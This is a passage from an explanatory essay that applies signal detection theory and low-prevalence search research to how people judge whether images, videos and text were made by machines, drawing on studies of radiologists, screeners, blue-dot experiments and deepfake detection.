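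Habit probably explains a good part of the misses in quick, simple searches. Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment averaged under three seconds per display, and Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, report that airport screeners often take around six. Radiologists take much longer, usually 30 to 90 seconds per X-ray according to Fleck and Mitroff, who cited the 2003 study by Gur and colleagues and expected that the low-prevalence effect would not explain errors in radiology.

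### Tests on radiologists and airport screeners

Evans and colleagues tested this in a working breast-screening clinic. They took 100 mammograms, 50 from women with cancer and 50 from women who had stayed free of it for at least two more years. Over nine months they added these cases, under fictitious names, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part. Each case went to one radiologist. They added the cases slowly enough that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a case as one of those added while reading it.

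Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours. Half the cases now showed cancer. Evans and colleagues left out of the comparison any case that the same radiologist had read in the clinic.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference was not statistically significant. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers and each of the other eight by at least one, so the signs of disease were visible in all 15 cases.

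Applying the formulas to these pooled rates gives a c of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were stricter in the clinic. But d′ was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.37 compared with 1.79 in the laboratory. Radiologists may have stopped searching sooner in the clinic, which would lower d′ as it did for the invented screener above. Interruptions, differences between the 14 clinic readers and the six laboratory readers, or chance in a set of only 50 cancers might also explain the drop.

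The radiologists also shifted their threshold less than an ideal judge would have. A threshold of 0.16 at a base rate of 1% is ideal for someone who considers a missed cancer about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. A reader who kept that weighting at a base rate of 50% should have moved the threshold by about 2.6, roughly six times as far as these radiologists did, and would have flagged nearly every healthy woman. The radiologists may have weighed the errors differently in the laboratory, where no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

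That difference between the settings is the study's main weakness. The base rate changed from clinic to laboratory, but so did other conditions, including the radiologists' knowledge that they were in an experiment. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that it was unavoidable. Radiologists would notice at once if half the women in a screening clinic had cancer, and a laboratory session with a realistic base rate would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms. Evans and colleagues also argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is plausible, but people who know that researchers are checking their answers may also try harder.

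Wolfe suggests that low prevalence causes perhaps half the errors in breast screening. The estimate comes from comparing the two miss rates in this one study and noting that 30% is at the top of the usual 20–30% range for screening. It assumes that the base rate caused the whole gap between clinic and laboratory, so it is better read as a rough upper guess than a measurement.

Airport screeners show a similar pattern. In 2013, Wolfe, Brunelli, Rubinstein and Horowitz reported on 125 newly trained American screeners who searched simulated bags in their final evaluation. In four of the five blocks, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and in the other, 50% did. The screeners caught a larger share of the threats in the 50% block, but that was also the only block in which they learned after each bag whether they had been right. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more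 frequent threats from the effect of feedback. Wolfe also cites a similar effect among cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a higher miss rate for baggage screening, as high as 95%. Without a matching test in which threats were common, such a figure can't show how much of the failure was due to rarity rather than to cluttered bags, poor images or well-hidden weapons.

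### What the pooled experiments show

The pooled analysis by Caruso and colleagues is the largest so far, with 62 comparisons between low and medium base rates. It includes neither the mammography study by Evans and colleagues nor the 2013 screener study, so those two count as separate evidence.

The average shift in the threshold, c, was g = −1.80. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual people vary. The minus sign means that c was lower at the medium base rate, so people were more willing to report a target. If thresholds follow a normal curve, about 96% of people facing rare targets were stricter than the average person at the medium base rate. Because g does not measure how far c itself moved, it cannot be compared with the ideal shift.

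The 95% confidence interval for that average runs from −2.14 to −1.46. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates the result of a new study, is much wider, from −3.50 to −0.10. A new experiment should therefore find a stricter threshold for rare targets, but the shift could be anywhere from very large to barely noticeable.

Sensitivity showed no reliable change (average difference 0.13, confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37), but people could still have quit earlier. As the table of invented bags shows, a person who quits sooner and also becomes stricter about calling each object a target can end up with nearly the same overall d′ as before.

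Caruso and colleagues found no detectable difference between novices and professionals. They also found no reliable effect of time limits or of whether people searched medical images, luggage, everyday objects or letters. The time-limit result suggests that misses are not entirely due to haste. However, these results don't rule out differences, and a larger set of professionals might still reveal one. Shifts were larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right.

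The larger shifts in small studies may mean that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think that real differences between experiments are a likelier cause, and that unpublished results could hardly reverse the direction of the effect. They seem right about the direction, but the size is less certain because fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria came with usable data. For some experiments that tested the same people at both base rates, they also had to use a calculation that understates the shift, which would work against any exaggeration from unpublished results.

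### A base rate that rises from near zero to a quarter

These experiments mostly compare a base rate of 2–5% with one of about 50%. Caruso and colleagues found few studies whose low base rate was above 10% or below 1%. The share of web pages containing AI-generated or AI-edited text has passed through these thinly studied ranges, rising from almost nothing before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. The experiments give good reason to expect that people will become readier to report a target at some point as the base rate rises from 2% to 50%, but they provide much less evidence about how far people's thresholds will have moved by the time it reaches a quarter.

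Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew roughly linearly with the gap between the two base rates. Each extra percentage point added about 0.05 to the size of g, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.10. The ideal threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds, so it follows a curve that matches this pattern at the ends but not in the middle.

| Base rate rises from 2% to | Share of the 2%-to-50% shift completed, straight line | Share completed, logarithm of the odds |
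|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 44% |
| 25% | 48% | 72% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

If people follow the logarithm, most of the loosening happens early, and a rise in targets from 1% to 10% of items has about as much effect as a rise from 10% to 50%. If they follow the straight line, about half of the loosening has happened by the time a quarter of items are targets.

Fleck and Mitroff's experiment allows a rough check because it included a 10% block. For the people who could not correct their answers, the formula gives a c of 1.37 at 2%, 0.99 at 10% and 0.59 at 50%, with d′ at about 3.7 throughout. About half of the shift in c between 50% and 2% had occurred by 10%, which is much closer to the logarithmic pattern. Ten people and a handful of false alarms are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to treat the straight line from the pooled studies as a law.

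Rarer targets are also missed more often when they appear in fewer than 1% of searches. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If detection rose linearly with frequency, a difference of about one percentage point should hardly matter, but it is a large change on a logarithmic scale.

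That comparison is imperfect because the rare items were different objects from the common ones, and players had less practice at recognising them. It also concerns how often particular items appeared, while illegal items as a whole were more common. Similarly, machine-made text may be common on the web while the work of one new image generator, or one unusual kind of coding error, remains extremely rare. A person could become more likely to suspect machine authorship in general and still miss the specific signs of something they rarely see.

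In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, half the participants searched for the rare targets first and half for the common ones, and the order made no systematic difference. People loosened their thresholds about as readily as they tightened them. But the session lasted about 80 minutes, and before each set of displays participants saw a message stating whether targets would be common or rare. The result may not carry over to machine output, because its base rate has risen over several years and most people have had to guess at it.

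## How feedback changes the direction of the shift

People who never learn whether their answers were right sometimes shift their thresholds the opposite way. As targets become rare, they widen the category to include borderline cases they would earlier have let pass. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues named this effect prevalence-induced concept change (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018). Someone scrolling past suspicious pictures is more like the people in those experiments than like a volunteer who sees "correct" or "incorrect" after every answer.

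### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

Levari and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time for half a second each, and asked whether each dot was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout, while for the others that share fell in steps from 50% to 6%. The first group judged the last 200 dots much as they had judged the first 200, but the second group became more likely to call dots in the middle of the range blue.

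This shift was hard to prevent. It still appeared when the experimenters warned students that blue dots would become less common, and when their share dropped suddenly. It also appeared when the experimenters asked students to answer consistently and offered $10 to the five who were most consistent.

The same thing happened with more complex categories, again only among students who saw the targets become rarer. In an experiment with 48 students, those who saw threatening faces fall from 50% to 6% of a series became more likely to see a threat in faces they had earlier judged harmless. Another 84 students acted as ethics reviewers and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For some of them, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and those students began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that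 causes itching, tell them it cures itching, and record their reactions. Of these experiments, the ethics review is closest to checking machine work, because the students judged written material against a standard.

The share of machine output is rising, so the reverse experiment is more relevant to authenticity. Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% for some of 22 students, who then became less likely to call mid-range dots blue. If people treated "machine-made" in the same way, they would want stronger signs of machine authorship as machine output spread, whereas an ideal judge would accept weaker ones.

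### Judging by comparison

One explanation is that people judge each item by comparing it with the others they have seen. Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed, breaks that comparison into two parts. An item's range position is how far it lies between the lowest and highest values in the series. Its rank is the share of items that fall below it. The judgment is a weighted average:

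judgment = w × range position + (1 − w) × rank

Suppose dots run from 0 (most purple) to 100 (bluest), and someone gives equal weight to a dot's position in the range and its rank among the dots, saying "blue" whenever the resulting judgment exceeds 0.5. If half the dots come from each half of the range, the boundary between purple and blue is at 50. If only 6% come from the blue half, a dot at 50 is still halfway along the range, but it is now bluer than 94% of the dots. The boundary drops to about 35, and the person calls many purplish dots blue. When blue dots become common again, the boundary moves back up.

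David Levari tested this explanation in 2022. Albrecht and Spektor report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that the effect shrank or disappeared when Levari made one category rarer while also extending its range. The formula predicts this. If the bluest dot in the example were at 200, the boundary would drop only to 42.

*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that replicated the colour shift. In a separate task, people rated how similar items were without naming categories, and their ratings also changed when 90% of the items came from one side. The other items in a series may therefore affect how things look to people, as well as which word they choose. But a rival model, in which people keep adjusting a threshold, also predicted the size and timing of the colour shift.

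Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect is universal. They cite experiments in which it appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which a theory based only on range and rank does not explain. They also trained a small neural network on a series in which one category became rare, and it came to favour the common category, the opposite of what Levari's students did. They conclude that simple learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the effect. However, the network learned from the correct answer to every training item, which makes it more like a person who gets feedback.

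### The same dots with and without feedback

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tested whether feedback could explain why some experiments find stricter thresholds for rare targets and others find looser ones. They analysed the answers of 51 people who judged similar blue and purple dots online. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In both sets, the share of blue dots dropped unannounced from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots.

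With feedback, people became stricter about what they called blue when blue dots became rare, and even called some of the bluest dots "not blue". Without feedback, the same people became looser. Sensitivity (d′) stayed largely the same. Other changes to the experiment, such as using red and green or asking people to respond only to targets, did not reverse the direction of the shift.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback monitor their errors, while people without it can monitor only how often they say yes. The invented judge in this table catches 80% of targets and wrongly flags 20% of non-targets at every base rate.

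| Targets per 100 items | "Yes" answers | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 2 | 18 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 75 | 65 | 15 | 5 |

When the base rate of targets falls from 50% to 10%, a judge with feedback learns that nine in ten errors are now false alarms and becomes stricter to avoid them. A judge without feedback notices only that they are answering "yes" half as often. This could mean that targets have become rarer or that the judge has become too reluctant to report them. A judge who suspects the latter will start saying "yes" to borderline cases.

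When the base rate rises to 75%, three in four errors are misses, so by the same reasoning a judge with feedback should say "yes" more readily. But a judge without feedback notices a lot of "yes" answers and may decide to be more careful.

This account does not easily explain one of Levari's results. Students who knew that blue dots were becoming less common had reason to expect to say "blue" less often, yet they widened the category. Range-frequency theory explains this better because it treats the comparison as automatic. But it does not explain why feedback made people stricter than they had been at the start instead of just keeping the boundary in place. Both processes may be at work, with feedback overriding the comparison when feedback is available.

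Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 people and a range of shapes from bumpy to rounded. Feedback again made people stricter when the target shape became rare. Without feedback, people became looser only if they did the half without feedback first. Those who had already done the half with feedback kept the strict threshold they had learned there.

### Faces, road hazards and blood cells

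Later experiments support the effect of feedback more strongly than the reversal without it. People who get feedback reliably become stricter about rare targets, which fits the larger shifts that Caruso and colleagues found in searches with feedback after every trial. Without feedback, the shift usually weakens or disappears, and clear reversals are uncommon.

Face-matching experiments ask whether two photographs show the same person, as a border officer does with a passport. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) summarises three such studies in which people got no feedback. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one loosened in the first study and loosened slightly in the second. In the third, *You shall not pass*, it did not change significantly.

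*When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking identity documents, reports that participants' thresholds shifted when they got explicit feedback. It also notes that such feedback is impossible in real security work, because anyone who knew the truth would not need a screener.

A study of road hazards allows a closer comparison. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed people dashboard videos lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard. Hazards appeared in 50% of videos in one session and 4% in the other. Each version of the experiment had a different group of 16 people.

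| Feedback | Hazards missed at 50% | Hazards missed at 4% | c at 50% | c at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every answer | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Only after a miss | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| None after individual answers | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

If each kind of mistake stays as serious as before, the ideal threshold rises by about 1.3 to 1.4 between these base rates. People with full feedback raised their thresholds by a little over half that amount. People with no feedback raised theirs by about a tenth of it, a change too small to be statistically significant, even though the experimenters told everyone that hazards would be relatively rare in the 4% session and showed them their overall accuracy every 60 videos. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* uses the same recorded answers, so it is not independent confirmation.

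People who heard only about their misses still became stricter when hazards were rare, possibly because they received fewer messages. At the miss rates in the table, they would have received about 35 messages in the 50% session and about five in the 4% session, so they had much less reason to say yes when hazards were rare.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe used images of white blood cells, some of them blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. They tested 25 novices and 21 people with professional experience, mostly medical technologists, and told none of them how common blast cells would be. With feedback, both groups set a stricter threshold as the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals' threshold changed less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly. Among participants who did the half without feedback first, the threshold loosened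 slightly, from 0.04 to −0.09 for novices and from 0.37 to 0.31 for professionals.

The people who did the half with feedback first are more informative about a rising base rate. They saw 240 images, 20% of which showed blast cells, and then 120 images without feedback, half of which did. In the second set, the novices' threshold averaged 0.89, where the most accurate setting is 0, and it did not loosen between the first 60 images and the last 60. The professionals also stayed strict, at 0.55. Both groups had learned a threshold suited to rare blast cells and kept it when the cells became common. Something similar could happen to people who formed their habits when machine output was scarce, although this evidence comes from 24 people and a few minutes of work.

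*How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, provides further evidence of this carry-over. According to Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, people were stricter after a block with feedback if targets had been rare in it, and looser if targets had been more common. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next block.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared target base rates of 80% and 20% in searches for a letter T among Ls. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. The 98 who received none missed about the same share at both base rates but raised more false alarms when targets were rare. This looks like a partial reversal, since simply loosening the threshold for reporting a target should also have reduced misses.

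Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that the reversal depends on how clear the category is. People can disagree about where blue ends, but a letter is either a T or an L, and blood cells are somewhere in between. Machine authorship could be clear or ambiguous, depending on the case. There is usually a definite answer to whether a camera took a photograph, even if the viewer can't see it. But whether a person wrote an essay that a language model then polished depends on what people mean by "wrote", so that boundary can shift more easily.

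### When people know the base rate but get no feedback

People can also become stricter about rare targets without feedback if someone tells them how rare the targets are. Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues showed this in 2021 with two experiments in which 39 and 57 students classified images of blood cells. The students practised with feedback and then worked without it. Before each block of images, the experimenters told them what share would show blast cells.

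In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the answers. Misses rose and false alarms fell as blast cells became rarer. At a base rate of 10%, the students missed 51.1% of blast cells. That is a poor result for detecting leukaemia, but it doesn't show that the students overreacted to the base rate, because a judge with a d′ of 1.29 who cared only about accuracy would miss about 85%.

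Epping and colleagues then drew seven students' answers at random for each image and took the majority, to test whether a group would do better. Voting reduced errors in most conditions. But at a 10% base rate, the majority missed more blast cells than the average individual did, and at 90% it wrongly flagged more healthy cells. In both cases, the error became more common as the number of voters rose from one to seven.

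If seven people each have an independent 30% chance of missing a target, their majority vote will miss it only 13% of the time. If each has a 51.1% chance, the majority will miss it about 52% of the time. Voting therefore reduces errors that fewer than half of people make, but increases errors that most people make. The direct harm here is small, but the usual remedy of asking more people no longer works.

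Online arguments about whether a picture is real often turn into an informal vote. If most commenters believe that nearly everything is machine-made, that shared bias may lead most of them to reject a genuine photograph. Adding more commenters would then make the wrong verdict more likely. This is an inference from the blood-cell results at a 90% base rate, where individuals wrongly flagged more than half of the healthy cells.

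A false figure can still affect people's judgments. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe an experiment by Littlefair and colleagues in which three groups of radiologists examined the same chest X-rays after hearing different figures for how common disease was. Expecting more disease led the radiologists to raise more false alarms, but the share of disease they found did not change significantly.

The evidence is less clear on how precise the information has to be. Trueblood's students knew the exact share and adjusted to it. People watching road videos heard only that hazards would be rare, and without feedback on each answer they barely adjusted. Levari's students heard that blue dots would become less common, and their judgments shifted in the opposite direction. An exact figure may work better than a general warning, but the tasks also differed in how clear the categories were and in whether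 people had practised with feedback.

### Predictions for machine output

The table applies these results to the two changes in machine output. Its entries are predictions, because the participants in these experiments did not judge AI material.

| Learns whether each verdict was right? | Knows the base rate? | Threshold for "machine-made" as machine output spreads | Threshold for "contains an error" as errors become rarer |
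|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Looser | Stricter |
| Yes | No | Looser, as feedback reveals the base rate | Stricter, as feedback reveals the base rate |
| No | Yes | Looser | Stricter |
| No | No | Little change, or stricter | Little change, or looser |

A forensic examiner who regularly takes tests with known answers gets feedback, at least on those tests, and so does a programmer who runs each piece of code soon after reviewing it. Both should adjust in the direction the ideal rule recommends. For the programmer, this means missing a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.

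Most readers and viewers get no such feedback. If they also have no idea how common machine output is, they will probably change their judgments little or demand stronger evidence before suspecting it. Little change is the safer prediction, because the only one of these experiments to raise the base rate gradually without feedback used coloured dots, the kind of material on which the reversal is strongest.

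The proposal experiment suggests that as clear mistakes disappear from machine work, a reviewer who gets no feedback and doesn't know the error rate may start sending back passages that would once have seemed acceptable. This is a different problem from missing errors. The reviewer could then believe that quality had not improved, because the number of complaints had stayed the same.

Feedback in everyday life is often one-sided. News reports expose machine-made pictures that fooled people, but a viewer who wrongly dismisses a genuine photograph may never hear about it. In the road experiment, the people who heard only about their misses had the lowest threshold of the three groups when hazards were common, though the groups were small and the differences between them modest. Such feedback might likewise make viewers quicker to suspect machine authorship as machine output spreads.

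## Judging whether something was made by a machine

*Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether the frequency of fakes affects how people judge authenticity. Participants watched silent 12-second videos of faces and judged whether each was real or a deepfake, a video in which software has altered or replaced the face. They missed more deepfakes when deepfakes were rarer, much as radiologists miss more tumours, and baggage screeners more weapons, when these are rare.

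### Fewer deepfakes, more misses

Each person judged 100 videos and learned after every answer whether it was right. Deepfakes made up half the videos for one group and a fifth for another. The test statistics imply about 90 people in each group.

| Share of deepfakes | Deepfakes caught | Real videos called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.3% | 28.1% | 1.29 | −0.01 |
| 20% | 54.8% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 |

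The threshold (c) rose sharply, while the small drop in sensitivity (d′) was not statistically significant. (The 2023 preprint, *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence*, has the threshold statistics for this condition and another one swapped.)

The ideal judge described earlier, who has a d′ of 1.29 and weighs both kinds of mistake equally, would catch 33% of the deepfakes at a base rate of 20%. People caught many more because they moved their thresholds less than half as far as they needed to for the best accuracy. They judged about 78% of the videos correctly, and would have scored 80% by calling every video real. These figures are averages over the whole session, so people may have moved their thresholds further by the end.

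Machine output is becoming more common, so the table is more useful read from the bottom row up. People who saw more deepfakes caught a larger share of them, but they also called 28% of real videos fake, compared with 16% among people who saw fewer deepfakes. However, no participant experienced an increase in deepfakes, and all of them got feedback that ordinary viewers don't get.

The deepfakes also came from a dataset released in 2019, and Josephs and colleagues had removed both the clips with glaring faults and those that nobody could tell from the originals. The d′ of 1.29 is therefore weak evidence of how well people would detect current deepfakes. The shift in the threshold is more likely to apply to them too, because similar shifts appear with material as different as dots, road hazards and blood cells.

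Three other groups judged sets of videos in which half were fake. One group saw only two seconds of each video, one had to count odd digits while watching, and one watched heavily compressed video. They caught 65% to 67% of the deepfakes, so none of these handicaps reduced detection as much as rarity did. All three lowered d′, but only the two-second limit also made people significantly stricter. Someone scrolling through a feed may face rarity, haste and distraction together, a combination the experiment did not test.

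Josephs and colleagues also took the majority verdict on each video. It was right 84% of the time when half the videos were fake and 82% when a fifth were, and they suggest that crowds are more resilient than individuals. But if four-fifths of the videos behind the second figure were real, a crowd that never reported a deepfake would have scored 80%. Voting made matters worse for Epping's students, most of whom missed the rarest blast cells. In the deepfake study, the average person caught slightly more than half of the rare deepfakes, so voting could do little to improve or worsen their detection.

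Feedback can change people's judgments even when the base rate stays the same. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 videos with sound, half of them fake, and told them after each answer whether the video was real. They then judged the same videos again in a new order. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%, and from 59.5% to 68.2% with a second set of videos. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer misses, while false alarms stayed the same.

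By the formulas, catching more fakes with no change in false alarms means a higher d′ and a slightly looser threshold. But people may simply have remembered some of the answers. If so, they remembered surprisingly little, since they still got about a third of the videos wrong minutes or hours after learning whether each one was fake.

### When nearly everything is machine-made

Few experiments use a set of items that is more than half machine-made. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) used a collection of news fragments, about 98% of them written by language models, and did not tell readers this. Readers rated each fragment on two sliders, one from machine to human and the other from fake to legitimate.

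A judge who knew the base rate would have put almost every fragment at the machine end of the first slider. The readers' average ratings for each of the six language models stayed near the middle of the 0-to-1 scale, between 0.44 and 0.55. This fits the earlier prediction that people who don't know the base rate will barely adjust to it, but the support is weak because no other group read a collection with a lower share of machine text.

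After about 30 fragments, readers became more likely to rate a fragment as fake, which Loth and colleagues attribute to tiredness. Readers can call a fragment fake without thinking a machine wrote it, so this does not show growing suspicion of machine authorship. The median reader stopped after 12 fragments, so the later ratings come from a persistent minority.

The paper reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, or about two each, yet it gives five as the minimum. If the judgments were split like the fragments, fewer than 50 concerned human writing, which is too few to establish that readers cannot tell it from machine writing. There are still essentially no measurements of how people judge authenticity when machines wrote well over half of the text.

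### Changing what people expect

Warnings can change the base rate people expect without changing the real one. In two survey experiments, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warning voters about deepfakes made them distrust political videos in general. People who had read about deepfakes were more likely to believe that the videos they watched were fake, even when the videos were real, and were no better at spotting manipulated ones. In the terms used here, the warning loosened the threshold for calling a video fake but did not change d′.

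*Unmasking Illusions* (2024) seems to contradict this. Its participants heard in advance about the typical flaws of deepfakes and the harm they can do, but their performance did not change significantly. They did seem more confident. On average, participants rated their confidence at 77.6%, while their accuracy was 65.6%.

But accuracy is a poor measure of what a warning does, because it can easily hide a large rise in suspicion. Suppose half the videos are fake and people with a d′ of 0.8 start from a neutral threshold, which gives an accuracy of about 66%. If a warning moves c to −0.3, they will call 46% of real videos fake, up from 34%. Yet their accuracy will fall by less than one percentage point, because the extra deepfakes they catch almost cancel out the extra real videos they reject.

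*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, from 2023, used videos of the actor Tom Cruise. People who watched a deepfake without any warning were no more likely to notice something out of the ordinary than people who saw only genuine videos. A warning gave another group a reason to suspect a video but little help in identifying the deepfake. They were told that at least one of the next five videos was a deepfake, and 78.4% of them failed to single it out. Among those who chose just one video, 39.3% chose correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing, and 60.7% chose a genuine one.

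A warning may matter more when people would not otherwise wonder whether a machine was involved. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 recent studies of whether people can recognise AI material. In one, Kober and colleagues had women chat by text with either a person or an AI system. Accuracy was 85% among women who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot, and 52% among those who did not. This gap is much larger than the effects in the deepfake experiments, but the study had only 21 participants, so the true gap could be much smaller.

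The difference may be due to what the warning added. Participants asked to label videos as real or fake in a deepfake experiment already know that some are fake. The unwarned women in the chat experiment had no reason to look for signs of a machine while they were talking.

Expectations also affect where people look. According to *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 review, Bozkir and colleagues found that leading people to expect synthetic faces changed their eye movements more consistently than whether the faces were actually real or synthetic. The expectation also improved some of their classifications.

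People's existing beliefs may have a similar effect. In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, a 2017 study of digitally altered photographs, people who thought such alterations were common caught slightly more of them. They may have been more willing to call any photograph altered, or they may have been better at spotting alterations and therefore had reason to think they were common. The experimenters measured these beliefs without trying to change them, so the result cannot separate the two explanations.

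Seeing AI images might also make people more suspicious of other images. *Detection and Spill-Over Effects of AI-Generated Images in Political Messages*, a 2026 paper, examines a different spill-over, the effect of AI images on the credibility of a message and its sender. In two experiments, 890 German speakers saw posts by invented charities and campaign groups, illustrated with real photographs, labelled AI images or unlabelled AI images. The mostly young and highly educated people in the first experiment were good at recognising the AI images, while the more representative sample in the second struggled without a label. Labels reduced trust in the message and the sender among people far from the political centre. The experiments leave open whether participants became more suspicious of other images.

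Suspicion may also depend on people believing that the material is mixed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon book reviews, cites research on the "Replicant Effect", in which readers distrusted AI-written text when they believed that some of the writing came from people and some from machines. This makes sense because a reader who thinks that everything, or nothing, is machine-written has no reason to single out one item. Much of the web was once written only by people but is now a mixture.

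### Trust by default

Many people don't consider whether a machine wrote what they are reading. In a study by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar, summarised by PsyPost, people judged the sender of an everyday message harshly if they knew that AI had written it. When they did not know, they assumed that a person had written it and formed a good impression of the sender. Molnar, who teaches at the University of Michigan, had noticed that academics were becoming suspicious of everything while other people were not, and suspected that academics' experience was unrepresentative.

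Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed to explain why people believe lies, offers a reason. The theory holds that people normally assume others are being honest, and consider the possibility of a lie only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive for lying, a contradiction or a warning from someone else. Even then, they conclude that the person is lying only if the evidence seems strong enough. This default serves people well because most of what they hear is honest.

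A person therefore judges something to be a lie in two steps. The possibility has to come to mind, and then there has to be enough evidence for it. The threshold in signal detection theory describes how much evidence is enough, which is the second step. Someone who has never thought to ask whether an email is machine-written doesn't have a strict threshold in that sense, even though a strict threshold can also lead a person to accept a machine-written email as human.

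The theory concerns honesty, so applying it to machine output requires some care. Knowing whether a person or an AI wrote an email doesn't tell us whether it is honest. But in both cases, how often a default assumption is right depends on the base rate. The assumption that a person wrote a text was almost always right when language models wrote almost nothing, and it is wrong more often now, whether or not anyone has noticed.

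*Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) uses the theory to analyze 918 ratings of news fragments. It describes "trusting" judges, who rated most fragments as human and legitimate, "skeptical" judges, who rated most as machine-made and fake, and a third group whose ratings followed no clear pattern. The task asked about the source of every fragment, so the trusting judges had already passed the first of Levine's steps. Their ratings are therefore better evidence of a strict threshold than of an unexamined default.

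### Why some studies find trust and others suspicion

Even when experimenters ask about every item, people lean towards "real" in some studies and "AI" in others. In two studies with images, these leanings differed widely.

Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, found that participants tended to judge faces as real. They gave ChatGPT photographs of strangers, asked for invented people with the same kind of face, background and lighting, and adjusted the brightness, contrast and blur of the results to match the originals. The 110 participants judged 96 faces, half of them synthetic, and got no feedback. They recognised only 20% of the synthetic faces, as estimated by the study's statistical model. Their average d′ was below zero, meaning that the synthetic faces looked more real to them than the real ones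 did.

*Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* found the opposite bias. In the experiment, 1,800 people judged political images drawn from a pool of 40 that had circulated on social media. Half the images were AI-generated. Half favoured Democrats and the rest favoured Republicans. People called 58.83% of the images AI-generated. They correctly identified 81.81% of the AI images but only 64.14% of the real photographs.

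The table compares these results with those of two more of Kramer's experiments, which used pictures of celebrities. The d′ and c values for the political images are calculated from the published percentages, while Kramer and colleagues reported their own values.

| Images, half of them AI-generated | AI images caught | Real images called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political images | 82% | 36% | 1.27 | −0.27 |
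| Strangers' faces | 20% | 38% | −0.50 | 0.51 |
| Celebrities' faces | 32% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Celebrities' faces, beside two real photographs | 56% | 38% | 0.46 | 0.10 |

People who saw political images and people who saw strangers' faces wrongly judged real pictures to be AI-generated almost equally often, 36% and 38% of the time. They differed in how often they recognized AI images, which is why the response-bias measure c makes the first group look suspicious and the second trusting.

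This is possible because c measures the cut-off from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint moves when AI images become more convincing. Suppose a viewer always labels as AI the 36% of real pictures that look most artificial. Against AI images with a d′ of 1.27, that viewer will catch 82% and have a c of −0.27. Against faces with a d′ of −0.50, the same cut-off will catch about 19% and give a c of 0.61. A single fixed cut-off would therefore produce something very close to both results.

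The material could account for nearly all of the difference between these two studies. This isn't proof, because the studies used different real pictures as well as different AI ones, and the similar false-alarm rates could be a coincidence. But a positive c in a study of very convincing fakes is not good evidence that people are trusting. The share of real items that people reject is a better guide, and it was about a third in both the "trusting" and the "suspicious" group.

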